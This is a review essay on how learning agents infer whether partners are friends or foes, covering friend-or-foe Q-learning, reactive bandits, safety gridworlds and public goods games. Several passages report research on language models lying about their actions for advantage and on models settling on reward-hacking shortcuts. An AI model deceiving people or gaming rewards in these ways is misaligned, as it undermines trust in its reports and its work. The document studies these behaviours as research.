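# Can artificial agents learn to tell cooperation from competition, and trust from deception?

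## The question and what is hidden from the agent

Multi-agent learning is the branch of machine learning that studies agents that learn while other agents act around them. An agent is any program or robot that observes its surroundings, chooses actions and learns from experience. Its partners are the other players it interacts with. They may be programs or people, and they may help it, compete with it, or do some of each. Many of the field's best-known successes came in chess, Go and two-player poker, where each side knows from the start that the other is an opponent. In markets, traffic and negotiation, an agent has to find out from experience who is working with it and who is working against it. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) introduced a small test of this skill, in which a friend, a foe or chance decides where a reward lies. *Modeling Friends and Foes* (2018) described the skill as desirable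 but poorly understood.

Suppose an agent has goods to take to a depot, and a stranger with a van offers to carry them. If the stranger delivers the goods, the agent earns 10 points. If the stranger steals them, the agent earns nothing. If the agent declines and walks, it earns 4 points, whatever the stranger is like.

The agent does not know whether its interests align with the stranger's, meaning whether the stranger also gains when the goods arrive. It also does not know what the stranger wants. Two drivers may both gain from a delivery, though one cares about the fee and the other about getting home by six. A third unknown is the stranger's strategy, the rule by which it responds to what others do. A driver who would like to keep the goods may still deliver them if more jobs are likely to follow. Finally, if the stranger says it is going to the depot anyway, the agent does not know whether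 that is true. Knowing one of these four things does not settle the others. For example, a driver who shares the agent's interests may pass on a wrong address by mistake, and a rival may tell the truth when doing so benefits it. Game theorists use the term "type" for the hidden facts that determine a partner's behaviour, such as its goals or strategy.

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) makes a similar distinction. It treats understanding a partner's behaviour, preferences and beliefs as one group of skills, and honest communication as another. One of its examples shows how ignorance of preferences can do harm by itself. Two researchers, Row and Column, each choose between problem C and problem D. Column prefers C whatever Row does. Row earns 1 point if they work on the same problem, loses 0.1 by working on C alone and gets 0 by working on D alone. Row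 should therefore choose C only if it thinks Column is at least 52% likely to do so. If Row has no idea what Column prefers, it may well choose D, and both then do worse than they could have, even though neither was hostile or lied.

### Three classes of game

Payoff tables give the alignment of interests an exact meaning. In a common-interest game every player gains or loses together. Two agents that must pick the same meeting place without talking are playing one (the row player's payoff comes first in each cell):

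| | Station | Café |
|---|---|---|
| **Station** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Café** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a zero-sum game one player's gain is the other's equal loss. The standard small case is Matching Pennies, in which the row player wins if the two coins match and the column player wins if they differ:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Heads** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Tails** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

Mixed-motive games are those in which the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. The best known is the prisoner's dilemma, with these payoffs in the version that Dafoe and colleagues give:

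| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 1, 1 | −0.5, 1.5 |
| **Defect** | 1.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

*A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) sorts multi-agent systems into the same three classes, which it calls cooperative, competitive and mixed-motive. The boundaries between them are less clear in practice. In Stag Hunt, two hunters do best by hunting a stag together, but a hunter who goes after the stag alone does worse than a partner who hunts a hare. Researchers often call the game cooperative, but by the strict definition it is mixed-motive, because some outcomes hurt only one player. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019), a survey of theory and algorithms, classifies a contest between two teams as mixed, although the teams' interests are directly opposed and those of teammates coincide.

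Pure conflict is rare. If each player only ranks the four outcomes of a two-by-two game, there are 144 distinct games, and Dafoe and colleagues point out that the great majority leave some room for common interest. Treating every stranger as an opponent therefore suits few of these games, though it fits the research literature better. They also found that papers in machine learning and reinforcement learning directed about 10–15% of their multi-agent citations to work on conflicting interests, compared with 2% for economics papers.

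An agent that knows the payoff table may still not know its partner's strategy. In one round of the prisoner's dilemma, defecting earns half a point more than cooperating whatever the partner does, so two players who reason this way each get 0 points instead of the 1 they would get if both cooperated. The iterated prisoner's dilemma repeats the round with the same players, and the best strategy then depends on the partner's, even though the payoff table stays the same. Suppose the partner plays tit-for-tat, which cooperates at first and afterwards copies the other player's last move. Steady cooperation then earns 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), where the discount factor γ is the weight a player gives to the next round's points relative to this round's. Steady defection earns 1.5 once and nothing after that, so cooperation is better whenever γ is above one third. Against a partner that always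 defects or always cooperates, the best response, meaning the strategy that earns the most against that partner, is to defect every round.

Crandall and Goodrich (2011), in *Learning to compete, coordinate, and cooperate in repeated games using reinforcement learning*, studied learners in roughly this position, which could observe their partners' actions but not their partners' payoffs. They reported that most leading algorithms of the time did badly in some important repeated games because the algorithms could not make profitable compromises.

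### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning is the usual method by which such agents learn. At each step the agent finds itself in a state, takes an action, receives a number called the reward and passes to a new state. Its policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and learning means changing the policy so that the discounted sum of rewards grows. Q-learning, one of the simplest algorithms, keeps a table of estimates Q(s, a), the long-run reward to expect from taking action a in state s. After each step it moves the old estimate a fraction α of the way towards what has just happened:

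Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ V(s′)]

Here r is the reward, s′ is the new state, and V(s′) is the value of that state. For a lone agent, V(s′) is the largest Q-value in s′.

*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Shoham, Powers and Grenager, 2003), an earlier survey with the same title, explains that a second learner breaks this scheme in two places. First, the reward now depends on what the partner did, so the table needs an entry for every combination of actions, which is easy to add. Second, the agent can no longer take the largest entry as the value of the state, because it controls only its own half of the combination. It has to assume something about what the partner will do instead. The partner may also be learning, in which case earlier evidence describes a player that has since changed.

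### Trust and deception

Trust means accepting a risk that benefits the agent only if the partner does not exploit it. Handing the goods to the stranger is an act of trust because the agent gives up a sure 4 points for a chance of 10. It is worth doing if the chance of delivery is above 40%. Economists measure trust with the trust game, in which one player hands money to another who is free to keep it. Trust in this sense is an action, distinct from the agent's estimate of the partner. A 70% estimated chance of delivery would justify handing over the goods here, but not if walking earned 8 points. Chelărescu (2021) observes in *Deception in Social Learning* that defection in a social dilemma is attractive partly because it requires no trust in anyone else's decisions.

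Deception is harder to define, and researchers disagree over whether it requires intent. Chelărescu quotes a definition from the biologically minded literature of the 1980s, "false communication that tends to benefit the communicator", which depends only on the effect. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey, acknowledges that the word usually implies intent but counts an AI system as deceptive, whatever its intent, if its signals lead a receiver to form a false belief and to act in ways that benefit the system. Taylor and Bergen (2025), in *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, also leave out intent because the field has not settled whether it is useful to attribute intention to a language model.

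Taylor and Bergen's experiment shows what can be learned using the definition by effect. A language model chose between two actions and wrote a message about its choice to another player, without any instruction to lie. The messages were cheap talk, meaning that sending one did not change the payoffs or commit anyone to an action, and the other player could not check whether it was true. A false message could win points in Matching Pennies, but it had little use in Stag Hunt and none in a game where every payoff was zero. In another condition, the other player had already moved, so a lie could not affect their choice. Taylor and Bergen ran each condition 144 times on each of 18 models. Every model misstated its action in at least some conditions, and the models were generally more likely to do so when it could benefit them.

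Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, objects to inferring deceit from a single false report. Suppose a machine flips one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time it trades and does not admit it, which looks like a cover-up, but the silence was not selected for its effect on anyone. Shkolnikov therefore reserves "deceit" for a misrepresentation of what the system knows, made with intent both to mislead and to achieve an objective, whether the objective is the system's own or given to it.

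The two camps differ more in their terms than in their methods. To check whether an agent says something false because misleading is to its advantage, Shkolnikov compares cases where misleading benefits the agent with cases where it does not, and Taylor and Bergen varied the same thing. For an agent that might be deceived, it is good enough to define deception as causing a false belief in another agent to one's own advantage, because that is the harm it needs to avoid. Intent becomes relevant when the agent has to predict its partner's next message, because a partner that means to mislead will tend to make false claims in its own favour, while one that is merely mistaken will err in both directions.

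### Friend or foe

Littman (2001), in *Friend-or-Foe Q-Learning in General-Sum Games*, offered a direct answer to the question of what to assume about a partner. The algorithm has one rule for friends and another for foes. A friend, it assumes, will choose whatever move maximises the agent's value, and a foe whatever move minimises it. For two players, with a₁ the agent's action and a₂ the partner's, the value of a state is

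- with a friend: V(s) = the maximum of Q(s, a₁, a₂) over both a₁ and a₂;
- with a foe: V(s) = the highest average of Q(s, a₁, a₂) that the agent can guarantee, by choosing the probabilities of its own actions, against the worst a₂.

The foe rule assigns probabilities to actions because an opponent can exploit a fixed choice. In Matching Pennies, a player who always shows heads loses every round to an opponent who has noticed, while one who shows heads at random half the time breaks even on average against anybody.

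Applied to the stranger with the van, the two rules part company at once.

| Agent's choice | Stranger delivers | Stranger keeps the goods |
|---|---|---|
| **Accept** | 10 | 0 |
| **Decline** | 4 | 4 |

Under the friend rule, the agent accepts and expects 10 points. Under the foe rule, it declines and is sure of 4. If it labels a thief a friend, it loses the 4 points it could have had by declining, and if it labels an honest stranger a foe, it forgoes 6. Experience does not correct the mistake. A thief's first theft enters the table as a zero under "accept, keeps the goods", but the friend rule takes the maximum over the stranger's moves as well as the agent's, so it ignores that zero however often the theft recurs.

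Ryu, Shin and Park (2021), in *Cooperative and Competitive Biases for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, applied the idea to neural networks and tested it in games such as one where three predators chase three faster prey. Their agents learned faster when the method assumed that allies would help them and enemies would hinder them, but the method has to be given labels for which agents are allies and which are enemies. A rival method in their comparison treats every other agent as an adversary, including teammates.

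The friend and foe rules have a deeper limit in mixed-motive games. In the prisoner's dilemma above, both recommend defection, so neither leads to mutual cooperation. The friend rule recommends it because the agent gets its largest payoff, 1.5, by defecting while its friend cooperates. Shoham and colleagues made the related objection that the algorithm's guarantees hold only if the estimated payoffs keep a special form throughout learning, and natural examples of this are hard to find outside common-interest and zero-sum games. In *A Retrospective for "Markov games that people play"*, Littman doubts whether the general case can be "meaningfully solved" at all.

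### Replacing the label with a belief

An alternative that Shoham and colleagues describe is for the agent to keep a belief about its partner and to choose the action with the highest expected value under it. A belief is a set of probabilities over the possible types or games, and Bayes' rule gives the way to revise it. With two possible types the rule is simplest in odds:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the observation under one type ÷ its probability under the other)

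Suppose a cooperative partner cooperates with probability 0.9 in each round, a competitive one cooperates with probability 0.3, and the agent initially considers the two types equally likely. Each cooperative move multiplies the odds in favour of the cooperative type by 0.9/0.3, or 3. Each defection multiplies them by 0.1/0.7, or 1/7. If the partner cooperates twice and then defects, the odds go from 1:1 to 3:1, then to 9:1, then to 9:7. The agent now gives the cooperative type a probability of 9/16, or about 56%.

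To act on this, the agent must use its beliefs about the partner's type to predict the partner's next move. If the partner has a 56% chance of being the cooperative type, the chance that it cooperates in the next round is about 64%. If cooperating means delivering the goods, accepting the stranger's offer is worth 6.4 points on average, compared with 4 points for walking away, so the agent should accept. If the partner had defected at the very first meeting, the odds of it being the cooperative type would be 1 to 7 and the chance of cooperation would be 37.5%. The offer would then be worth slightly less than walking away.

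The arithmetic is easy because the example supplies the two types and the figures 0.9 and 0.3, and assumes that a partner's moves in different rounds are independent once its type is given. A partner that cooperates in order to win the agent's trust violates that assumption. Five cooperative moves in a row bring the odds that the partner is cooperative to 243 to 1, and it then takes three defections before the agent considers the partner more likely to be competitive. A learning agent must work out from experience what the types are and how each behaves, and it can be badly wrong if it has never met a partner that cooperates to win trust.

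### What counts as telling the difference

An agent's behaviour can suit its partner for three reasons, which can look alike from outside. A designer may have told the agent the context, as with the friend and foe labels. Its training reward may have favoured cooperation, in which case it will stay generous to a partner that exploits it. Or it may have inferred the context from evidence. A test for inference gives the agent no label, pairs it with partners it did not meet in training, and checks whether its behaviour changes correctly with the hidden context.

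The word "correctly" excludes agents that only become warier of everyone after a loss. The agent must also have no accidental labels to rely on, such as a colour or a starting position that always goes with hostile partners. New partners matter because agents can otherwise memorise the old ones. Chelărescu notes that agents trained against copies of themselves can coordinate perfectly with those copies and still generalise poorly to strangers. Littman used a version of this check in his earlier experiments, freezing each trained agent's behaviour and then setting new learners against it. In his retrospective, he concedes that the training opponent's behaviour limits what the agent sees, so a poor result may reflect narrow experience rather than an inability to learn.

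Because the test concerns behaviour, an agent can pass part of it without holding anything like a belief. Tit-for-tat adjusts properly to an unfamiliar partner, whether a constant defector or another tit-for-tat player, by copying its last move. Dafoe and colleagues would count even this as a kind of understanding, since their definition includes predictions that are only implicit in a strategy. But tit-for-tat responds to one defection after two cooperative moves exactly as it does to three defections in a row, and it never finds the best response to a partner that always cooperates. Distinguishing inference from a well-chosen reflex therefore requires a range of partners wide enough to include such cases.

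## Does the environment help or hinder the agent?

Sometimes an agent can observe only its own actions and the rewards that follow. Suppose a delivery robot finds the front gate shut most mornings and never sees anyone near it. A caretaker's timetable would explain this as well as someone who wants to keep the robot out. The robot can still learn something if it starts choosing between the front and back gates by coin toss. A caretaker following a timetable would keep shutting the same gate as before, but someone who had been anticipating the robot's route could no longer predict it.

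*Modeling Friends and Foes* uses this difference to define friendly and adversarial environments. A friendly environment reacts to the agent's private strategy in a way that raises the agent's payoff, and an adversarial one reacts in a way that lowers it. The private strategy is the set of probabilities with which the agent will choose its actions, not the action it ends up taking. An environment might have information about these probabilities from past experience or from spying on the agent. An environment that does not react to them is indifferent, whatever payoff the agent gets. By this definition, a gate that stays shut every morning is indifferent, even though it hinders the robot.

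The definition does not depend on the environment's own payoff. A shop that stocks whatever a regular customer tends to buy is friendly in this sense even if its owner cares only about sales.

### The cost of reacting

The paper treats the encounter as one round of a game. The agent chooses an action x, the environment chooses z, and the agent receives a payoff U(x, z). Each side has a prior strategy, Q(X) for the agent and Q(Z) for the environment, which it plays if it has no information about the other. Each can move to a new strategy, P(X) or P(Z), at a cost that grows with the distance from the prior. A single objective function covers both sides:

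J = E[U(X, Z)] − (1/α) D(P(X) ‖ Q(X)) − (1/β) D(P(Z) ‖ Q(Z))

The first term is the agent's expected payoff, and the other two are penalties for deviation. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is the sum of P log(P/Q) over all the options, and is zero when P and Q are the same. The agent chooses P(X) to maximize J, and α determines the size of the penalty for departing from its prior.

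The sign of β determines whether the environment helps or hinders the agent. If β is positive, the environment also maximises J, so it favours a high payoff for the agent, even at some penalty for deviating from its prior. If β is negative, the environment minimises J. The last term is then positive, so deviation is still penalised, and the environment has to weigh that penalty against the damage it can do. The size of β determines how far the environment can move from its prior. When β is near zero, even a small deviation carries a large penalty, so the environment stays close to its prior. When β is large, whether positive or negative, the environment can set the payoff almost freely.

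The size of β therefore depends on both willingness and ability. A devoted friend who understands the agent's plans poorly may have the same β as a lukewarm friend who understands them well, and the agent could not tell the two apart from its rewards.

The environment's best reaction follows from the objective. Let U(z) be the payoff the agent can expect, given its strategy, if the environment chooses z. At the optimum, shifting a little probability from one option to another must make no difference to J, which means that U(z) − (1/β) log(P(z)/Q(z)) has the same value for every z. Solving for P(z) gives

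P(z) = Q(z) exp(β U(z)) / N

where N is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. A friendly environment multiplies the prior probability of each option by a factor that rises with the agent's payoff, and for a hostile one the factor falls. The agent's best response has the same form, with α in place of β, and the paper proves that there is always at least one pair of strategies in which each is the best response to the other.

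### Four bandits

The paper illustrates the rule with four bandits, which are slot machines with unknown payouts. Each has two arms and hides a reward of 1 behind one of them in every round. All four have the prior (0.4, 0.6), a slight bias towards the second arm, and differ only in β.

One strategy is to toss a fair coin in each of 1,000 rounds to choose between two arms. Another is to pull one arm 500 times and then the other 500 times. Both use each arm about equally often, but under the fixed plan the agent's private strategy in each round is to pull one particular arm with certainty.

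Take the friendly bandit with β = 1 and an agent that is sure to pull the first arm. The payoff U(z) is 1 if the reward is behind the first arm and 0 if it is behind the second. The rule multiplies 0.4 by e, which gives 1.087, and leaves 0.6 as it is. The reward is therefore behind the first arm with probability 1.087/1.687, or 0.64. If the agent tosses a coin instead, U(z) is 0.5 for both arms, both prior probabilities grow or shrink by the same factor, and the bandit ends up back at its prior whatever its β. The agent then wins half the time. The rule gives these chances of a reward:

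| Bandit | β | Sure to pull arm 1 | Sure to pull arm 2 | Average of the two | Coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Indifferent** | 0 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| **Friendly** | 1 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| **Adversarial** | −1 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| **Very adversarial** | −2 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.50 |

### Being predictable on purpose

An agent that always chooses by tossing a coin could play these bandits forever without learning which are friendly and which are hostile. To find out, it must sometimes act predictably, and a hostile environment will exploit it when it does.

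Predictable pulls help the agent tell a friendly bandit from a hostile one. Suppose the agent knows the prior and thinks β = 1 and β = −1 are equally likely. It pulls the first arm as planned and wins. Its chance of winning was 0.64 with the friendly bandit and 0.20 with the hostile one, so the odds are now about 3.3 to 1 that the bandit is friendly. If it then pulls the second arm as planned and wins again, the odds rise to 7.4 to 1. If a coin flip had picked both arms, the same two wins would have left the odds at 1 to 1, because the agent would have been equally likely to win with either bandit.

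The agent needs about seven predictable pulls on average, split between the arms, to reach odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the true answer. Compared with choosing arms by coin toss, those pulls lose the agent about 1.6 rewards if the bandit is hostile and gain it about 1.6 if the bandit is friendly. If the two are equally likely, the agent loses nothing on average by running the test, and it keeps gaining afterwards if the bandit is friendly. The agent loses more when the bandit is more hostile, with each predictable pull losing 0.37 of a reward at β = −2.

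The agent can limit the damage by being only partly predictable. If it favours one arm three to one and then favours the other by the same ratio, it earns 0.39 per round from the very adversarial bandit instead of 0.13, but it learns less from each round. This caution matters more outside bandit problems, where the agent may lose everything in one bad round.

An agent that does not know the bandit's prior also needs the coin tosses. If it pulls only the second arm and wins 60% of the time, it may be facing an indifferent bandit with a bias towards that arm or a mildly friendly bandit with no bias. When the agent chooses by coin toss, the bandit places the reward according to its prior alone, so the reward would be behind the second arm 60% of the time in the first case and 50% in the second. The agent can use these rounds as a baseline and check whether the reward's placement differs when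 its choices are predictable.

### The best reply to a friend and to a foe

A friendly environment can put the reward where the agent will look only if it can predict where that is. Any randomness in the agent's strategy causes some misses, so with the friendly bandit above, the agent should pull the second arm every time, which earns 0.80 per round.

A hostile environment uses the same foresight to put the reward elsewhere, so the agent has to be less predictable. Against the very adversarial bandit, the equilibrium strategy for a highly rational agent is to pull the second arm about 60% of the time. At that rate, the bandit's hostility cancels out its bias towards that arm, so the reward is equally likely to be behind either arm and the agent gains nothing by changing how often it pulls each one. If the hostility is weak, however, with β above about −0.4, the bandit's reaction is too small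 to overcome its bias, and the agent does best by pulling the second arm every time.

An environment's friendliness can also change which action is best. In another experiment in *Modeling Friends and Foes*, a bandit had four arms with bell-shaped payoff distributions. From the first arm to the last, the mean rose from −0.2 to 0.2 and the standard deviation fell from 2 to 1, so the arm with the highest mean also varied the least. When β was close to zero, the agent mostly pulled that arm. As β rose towards 3, the agent's strategy became deterministic but switched to arms with lower means and wider spreads.

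The response rule explains the switch. For a bell-shaped distribution with standard deviation σ, multiplying by exp(β U) raises the mean by βσ². At β = 0.5, a friend can raise the mean of the widest arm by about 2 points and that of the narrowest by 0.5, assuming the distributions have no cut-off. An agent that recognised the bandit as a friend but underestimated how strongly it reacted would choose the wrong arm.

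The paper found a similar pattern in a classification task. The agent chose a line to separate 25 points into two classes, and the environment chose the labels. A slightly hostile environment moved the labels of one class towards the agent's dividing line, and a more hostile one flipped the labels. The agent recovered much of its accuracy by randomising a little among classifiers.

### From a definition to a detector

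In all these experiments, β was an input. The paper describes what an agent should do once it knows the environment's attitude, and suggests two ways to learn that attitude.

One approach is Thompson sampling, in which the agent keeps a belief about the unknown quantities, draws one set of values from it at random each round, and plays as if those values were true. Here the unknowns are β and the environment's prior. Whenever the agent draws a friendly β, it plays predictably, and the rewards from those rounds are the informative ones. The agent therefore tests the environment without a separate rule for doing so. But an agent that has become convinced the environment is hostile will rarely draw a friendly value, so it will be slow to notice if it was wrong.

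This method had already worked on a narrower problem. Ortega, Kim and Lee (2015), in *Reactive bandits with attitude*, studied bandits with a single attitude parameter that ran from cooperative through indifferent to fully adversarial, and had the agent learn its strategy from the rewards it received. In the poster version, they reported that the agent learned the true parameter very quickly and that its mixed strategy converged to the optimum, while the choices of UCB1, a standard bandit algorithm, did not. Nobody told the agent the bandit's attitude, so it had to infer it from evidence. But it already had a correct model of how such bandits react and needed only to estimate the parameter. That model would not have helped in an environment that reacted in some other way.

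The other suggestion is to test for spying directly. Suppose the agent pulls the first arm in two different rounds, once because a coin came up heads and once because it had planned to all along. An environment without access to the agent's strategy cannot respond differently to these two rounds. The friendly bandit in the example above has the reward behind that arm 40% of the time when the coin decides and 64% of the time when the pull is planned. For the hostile bandit with β = −1, the figures are 40% and 20%. The paper proposes to measure this dependence as the mutual information between the agent's strategy and the environment's choice, given the agent's action. Mutual information is zero if knowing one quantity does not help to predict the other. A positive value shows that the environment is reacting to the strategy, but both friendly and hostile environments produce positive values,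 so the agent still has to use its rewards to distinguish them.

The test also requires the agent to know which arm the environment chose. With two arms and one reward, this is easy, because if one arm is empty, the reward was behind the other. With more arms, if the agent picks an empty one, the reward could have been behind any of the others.

Either method needs many rounds, but the definition covers only one. To combine evidence across rounds, the agent has to assume something about how they are related, for instance that β stays the same. If a bandit was friendly for fifty rounds and then turned hostile, that assumption would fail and the agent's belief would lag behind the change.

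### The friend-or-foe gridworld

In practice a partner can rarely read an agent's strategy and must guess it from past behaviour, as in the friend-or-foe environment in *AI Safety Gridworlds*. A gridworld is a small board on which the agent moves one square at a time. In each episode the agent starts in one of three rooms. Each room has two boxes, only one of which holds a reward. A friend has placed the reward in the green room, a foe has placed it in the red room, and its location in the white room is random. The agent loses a point for every step and gains 50 for the reward.

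The friend and the foe both predict which box the agent will open, using a smoothed record of its past choices that gives recent ones more weight. The friend puts the reward in the box the agent seems most likely to open, and the foe puts it in the least likely one. The agent is meant to stick to one box in the green room, choose at random in the red room, and treat the white room as an ordinary bandit problem.

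Randomising is the right strategy in the red room only if the agent has no memory. Suppose an agent alternates between left and right. After it opens the left box, the foe's estimate for left is above one half, so the foe puts the reward on the right, where the agent goes next. That choice pulls the estimate for left just below one half, so the foe moves the reward to the left, where the agent goes next. After the first round, the alternating agent always wins, however heavily the foe weights recent choices. The same agent would get only 0.13 per round from the very adversarial bandit, which reacts to the agent's plan for the current round rather than to its past choices.

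The paper reports results for two algorithms that were recent at the time: Rainbow, a neural-network version of Q-learning, and A2C, which learns the probabilities of its actions directly. Each trained for a million steps with 20 random seeds, and the researchers discarded the worst quarter of the runs. The agents could not see the predictor's record and had no memory, so they could not alternate. The paper therefore compared them with the best fixed policy.

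With the friend, both algorithms converged to the best behaviour on most seeds. Rainbow also did well in the white room on most seeds. It had trouble in the red room because an algorithm that always takes the action with the highest value has no natural way to randomise. Rainbow instead relied on its exploration mechanism, which replaces a fraction of its moves with random ones. It learned to walk up into the wall and stay there until a random move sent it left or right.

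This worked while random moves were common, but the training schedule reduced their share from 100% to 1%. If a random move is equally likely to go in any of four directions, Rainbow would then step sideways about once in 200 moves, and an episode lasts at most 100 moves. A2C didn't need the trick because it learned a policy that was itself random, and it came close to the best fixed policy in all three rooms.

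For simplicity, the researchers trained a separate agent on each room. They used the same algorithm for all three, but no agent had to work out which room it was in. A2C's result therefore shows that an agent can adapt its behaviour to a friend or a foe through a million steps of trial and error, but not that it can recognise either. Training one agent on all three rooms would not have tested recognition either, because the agent could have told the rooms apart by colour. Such a test would need rooms that look identical and an agent that remembers its earlier choices and rewards.

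### Modelling the foe

Gallego, Naveiro and Rios Insua (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning under Threats*, returned to the red room with agents that explicitly predict their adversary. As in Littman's algorithm, the Q-table covers both the agent's action a₁ and the adversary's action a₂, but the value of a state is now

V(s) = the maximum over a₁ of the average of Q(s, a₁, a₂), weighted by the agent's belief about a₂.

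Instead of assuming the best or the worst a₂, this rule uses whatever the agent has learned to expect.

Two of the learners form that expectation differently. A level-1 learner assumes the adversary will keep acting as it has, and counts how often it has used each action. Because the adversary adapts, old counts become unreliable, so the learner multiplies all its counts by 0.8 before each update, which in effect limits its memory to about the last five actions. A level-2 learner assumes that the adversary is itself a level-1 learner. It maintains an estimate of the adversary's Q-table and uses it to predict the adversary's next action.

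Gallego and colleagues first tested the learners in a simplified version with no room to cross. The right box earned 50 points and the wrong one lost 50. As in the original, the adversary predicted the agent with a smoothed record. Over 5,000 episodes, the adversary exploited an ordinary Q-learner, which lost points. The level-1 learner with forgetting averaged about zero, the same as choosing at random. The level-2 learner gained points, which is possible because the adversary's rule is predictable too. When the researchers put the room back and deducted 1 point per step, the ordinary learner did even worse, but the level-2 learner still gained points.

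The level-2 learner's model of its adversary was wrong in detail, since the adversary followed a smoothing rule and had no Q-table, but it was evidently close enough to be useful. However, the designers had also built in the assumption that the adversary's reward was the opposite of the learner's, so the learner only had to learn what kind of foe it faced. The experiments had no green room, where this assumption would have led the learner to expect a helpful friend to work against it.

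A later, longer version of the work, *Opponent Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues, 2019), partly relaxes such assumptions. The agent averages over several models of its opponent and updates its belief about them as it plays. The paper focuses on security, so it considers hostile opponents, but the averaging doesn't require hostility. A designer could include a friend by giving one of the models the same reward as the agent.

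### Language models in the three rooms

Language models have since attempted the same environment. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, converted the gridworlds into text and tested four models from 2025 without any training on the task. The prompt showed the model the grid, the symbol that stood for it and the four possible moves, along with up to four earlier steps. It did not mention boxes, friends, foes or rewards. The average scores over 100 episodes, with a maximum that Çağatan and Zhao put at roughly 40, were as follows:

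| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| **GPT-4.1-mini** | 22.3 |
| **Qwen3-235B-Instruct** | 27.7 |
| **GPT-5-mini** | 32.5 |
| **Qwen3-235B-Thinking** | 38.4 |

These high scores are hard to interpret as detection. The models never saw their rewards or anything from earlier episodes, so they had no evidence of whether they faced a friend or a foe. A model can do well in the green room just by having a habit, since the friend will learn it.

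Habit alone does not explain the best result, however. The reward is worth 50 points and each step subtracts one, so Qwen3-235B-Thinking's average of 38.4 means that it found the reward in more than three quarters of its episodes. An agent that always opened the same box would, once the predictors had learned its habit, find the reward every time with the friend and never with the foe. Even with perfect luck in the white room, it would succeed only two thirds of the time if the three rooms came up equally often. The model must have found the reward with the foe fairly often, perhaps because its choices happened to vary or because the foe had too short a record to predict them. Çağatan and Zhao give no scores by room, which might have shown where the extra successes came from.

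Another of their results shows that a good score can be misleading. In a gridworld that tests whether an agent resists being switched off, Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored well on safety because it mistook the tile that interrupts it for an object to collect.

Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller language models by reinforcement learning, though on other gridworlds. In two of these, a shortcut earned reward at the expense of the intended task, and models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters settled on the shortcut without finding the intended solution. In one of the two, the researchers tried a prompt that encouraged exploration, but it only delayed this. If the same happened in the friend-or-foe rooms, it would make learning to probe harder, because an agent that probes a possible foe gives up some reward now for information that helps it earn more later.

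## Are the players' interests aligned?

A bandit can help or hinder an agent without having anything to gain. When the partner has payoffs of its own, the agent also needs to know whether an outcome that is good for one of them is good for both. It may have to work this out without seeing the partner's payoffs, or with only a rough idea of what cooperation is worth. The public goods game suits this problem because a single number determines how far the players' interests align, and an experimenter can make the players uncertain about that number.

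### The public goods game

Each of n players starts with the same number of coins and either contributes them all to a common pot or keeps them. An organiser multiplies the pot by a factor f and shares it equally among all the players, including those who contributed nothing. A player therefore receives

payoff = (f/n) × (all coins contributed) + (coins the player kept)

Each coin in the pot brings f coins to the group but only f/n to the player who contributed it. The group gains from a contribution if f is above 1, and the contributor gains if f is above n. With two players and 4 coins each, the three ranges look like this:

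- At f = 0.5, two contributors turn 8 coins into 4 and get 2 each, when they could have kept 4. A contribution costs the contributor 3 coins and gives the partner 1.
- At f = 1.5, two contributors get 6 coins each, but a contribution still costs the contributor 1 coin while giving the partner 3. This is a prisoner's dilemma.
- At f = 3.5, two contributors get 14 coins each. A contribution earns the contributor 3 coins and the partner 7.

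In *Emergent Cooperation and Deception in Public Good Games*, Orzan, Acar and colleagues (2023) extended the standard game, in which f lies between 1 and n, to cover all three ranges, which they call competitive, mixed-motive and cooperative. The competitive range is not strictly zero-sum, since at f = 0.5 the players end up with 8 coins between them if both keep their coins and only 4 if both contribute.

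### Noisy readings of the factor

Orzan, Acar and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent Cooperation under Uncertain Incentive Alignment*, trained a pool of ten deep Q-learners, which use a small neural network instead of a Q-table. In each of 10,000 training epochs, two agents from the pool played 200 rounds with a value of f between 0.5 and 3.5. Each agent learned independently, and in the basic version its only input was a reading of f. The reading was either exact or had random error with a standard deviation of 2, and negative readings were set to zero.

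The researchers measured how often the agents contributed at four values of f, averaged over 20 runs. The last three columns show two remedies that they tried against the noise:

| f | Exact reading | Noisy reading | Noise, with reputation | Noise, with intrinsic reward | Noise, with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0.5** | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| **1.0** | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
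| **1.5** | 0.78 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| **3.5** | 0.98 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.83 |

Noise sharply reduced cooperation at f = 1.5 and f = 3.5 but barely changed it at the two lower values. This is partly because the agents already kept their coins almost every time in the competitive games, so cooperation had little room to fall.

However, noise alone should not have had this effect. In a single round, contributing earns 2f − 4 coins more than keeping, whatever the partner does, so a self-interested agent should contribute when it expects f to be above 2. Because the training values were spread evenly around 2, it should contribute whenever its reading is above 2. Such an agent would contribute 23% of the time at f = 0.5 and 77% of the time at f = 3.5. The trained agents contributed 9% and 40% of the time, as if they required a reading of about 3 to 4. One possible reason is that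 keeping earns at least 4 coins in every game, while contributing earns anywhere from 1 to 14, so the value of contributing is harder to learn from unreliable readings.

The two large drops also differ in whether keeping was a mistake. At f = 3.5 it was, and it reduced the average payoff from 13.8 coins per round to 8. At f = 1.5, a self-interested player would keep in any single round, and ordinary Q-learners with exact readings did so. The surprising figure was the deep Q-learners' 78%, which Orzan and colleagues suggest arose because cooperative games made up more of the training range than competitive ones and influenced behaviour in the games that fall between the two.

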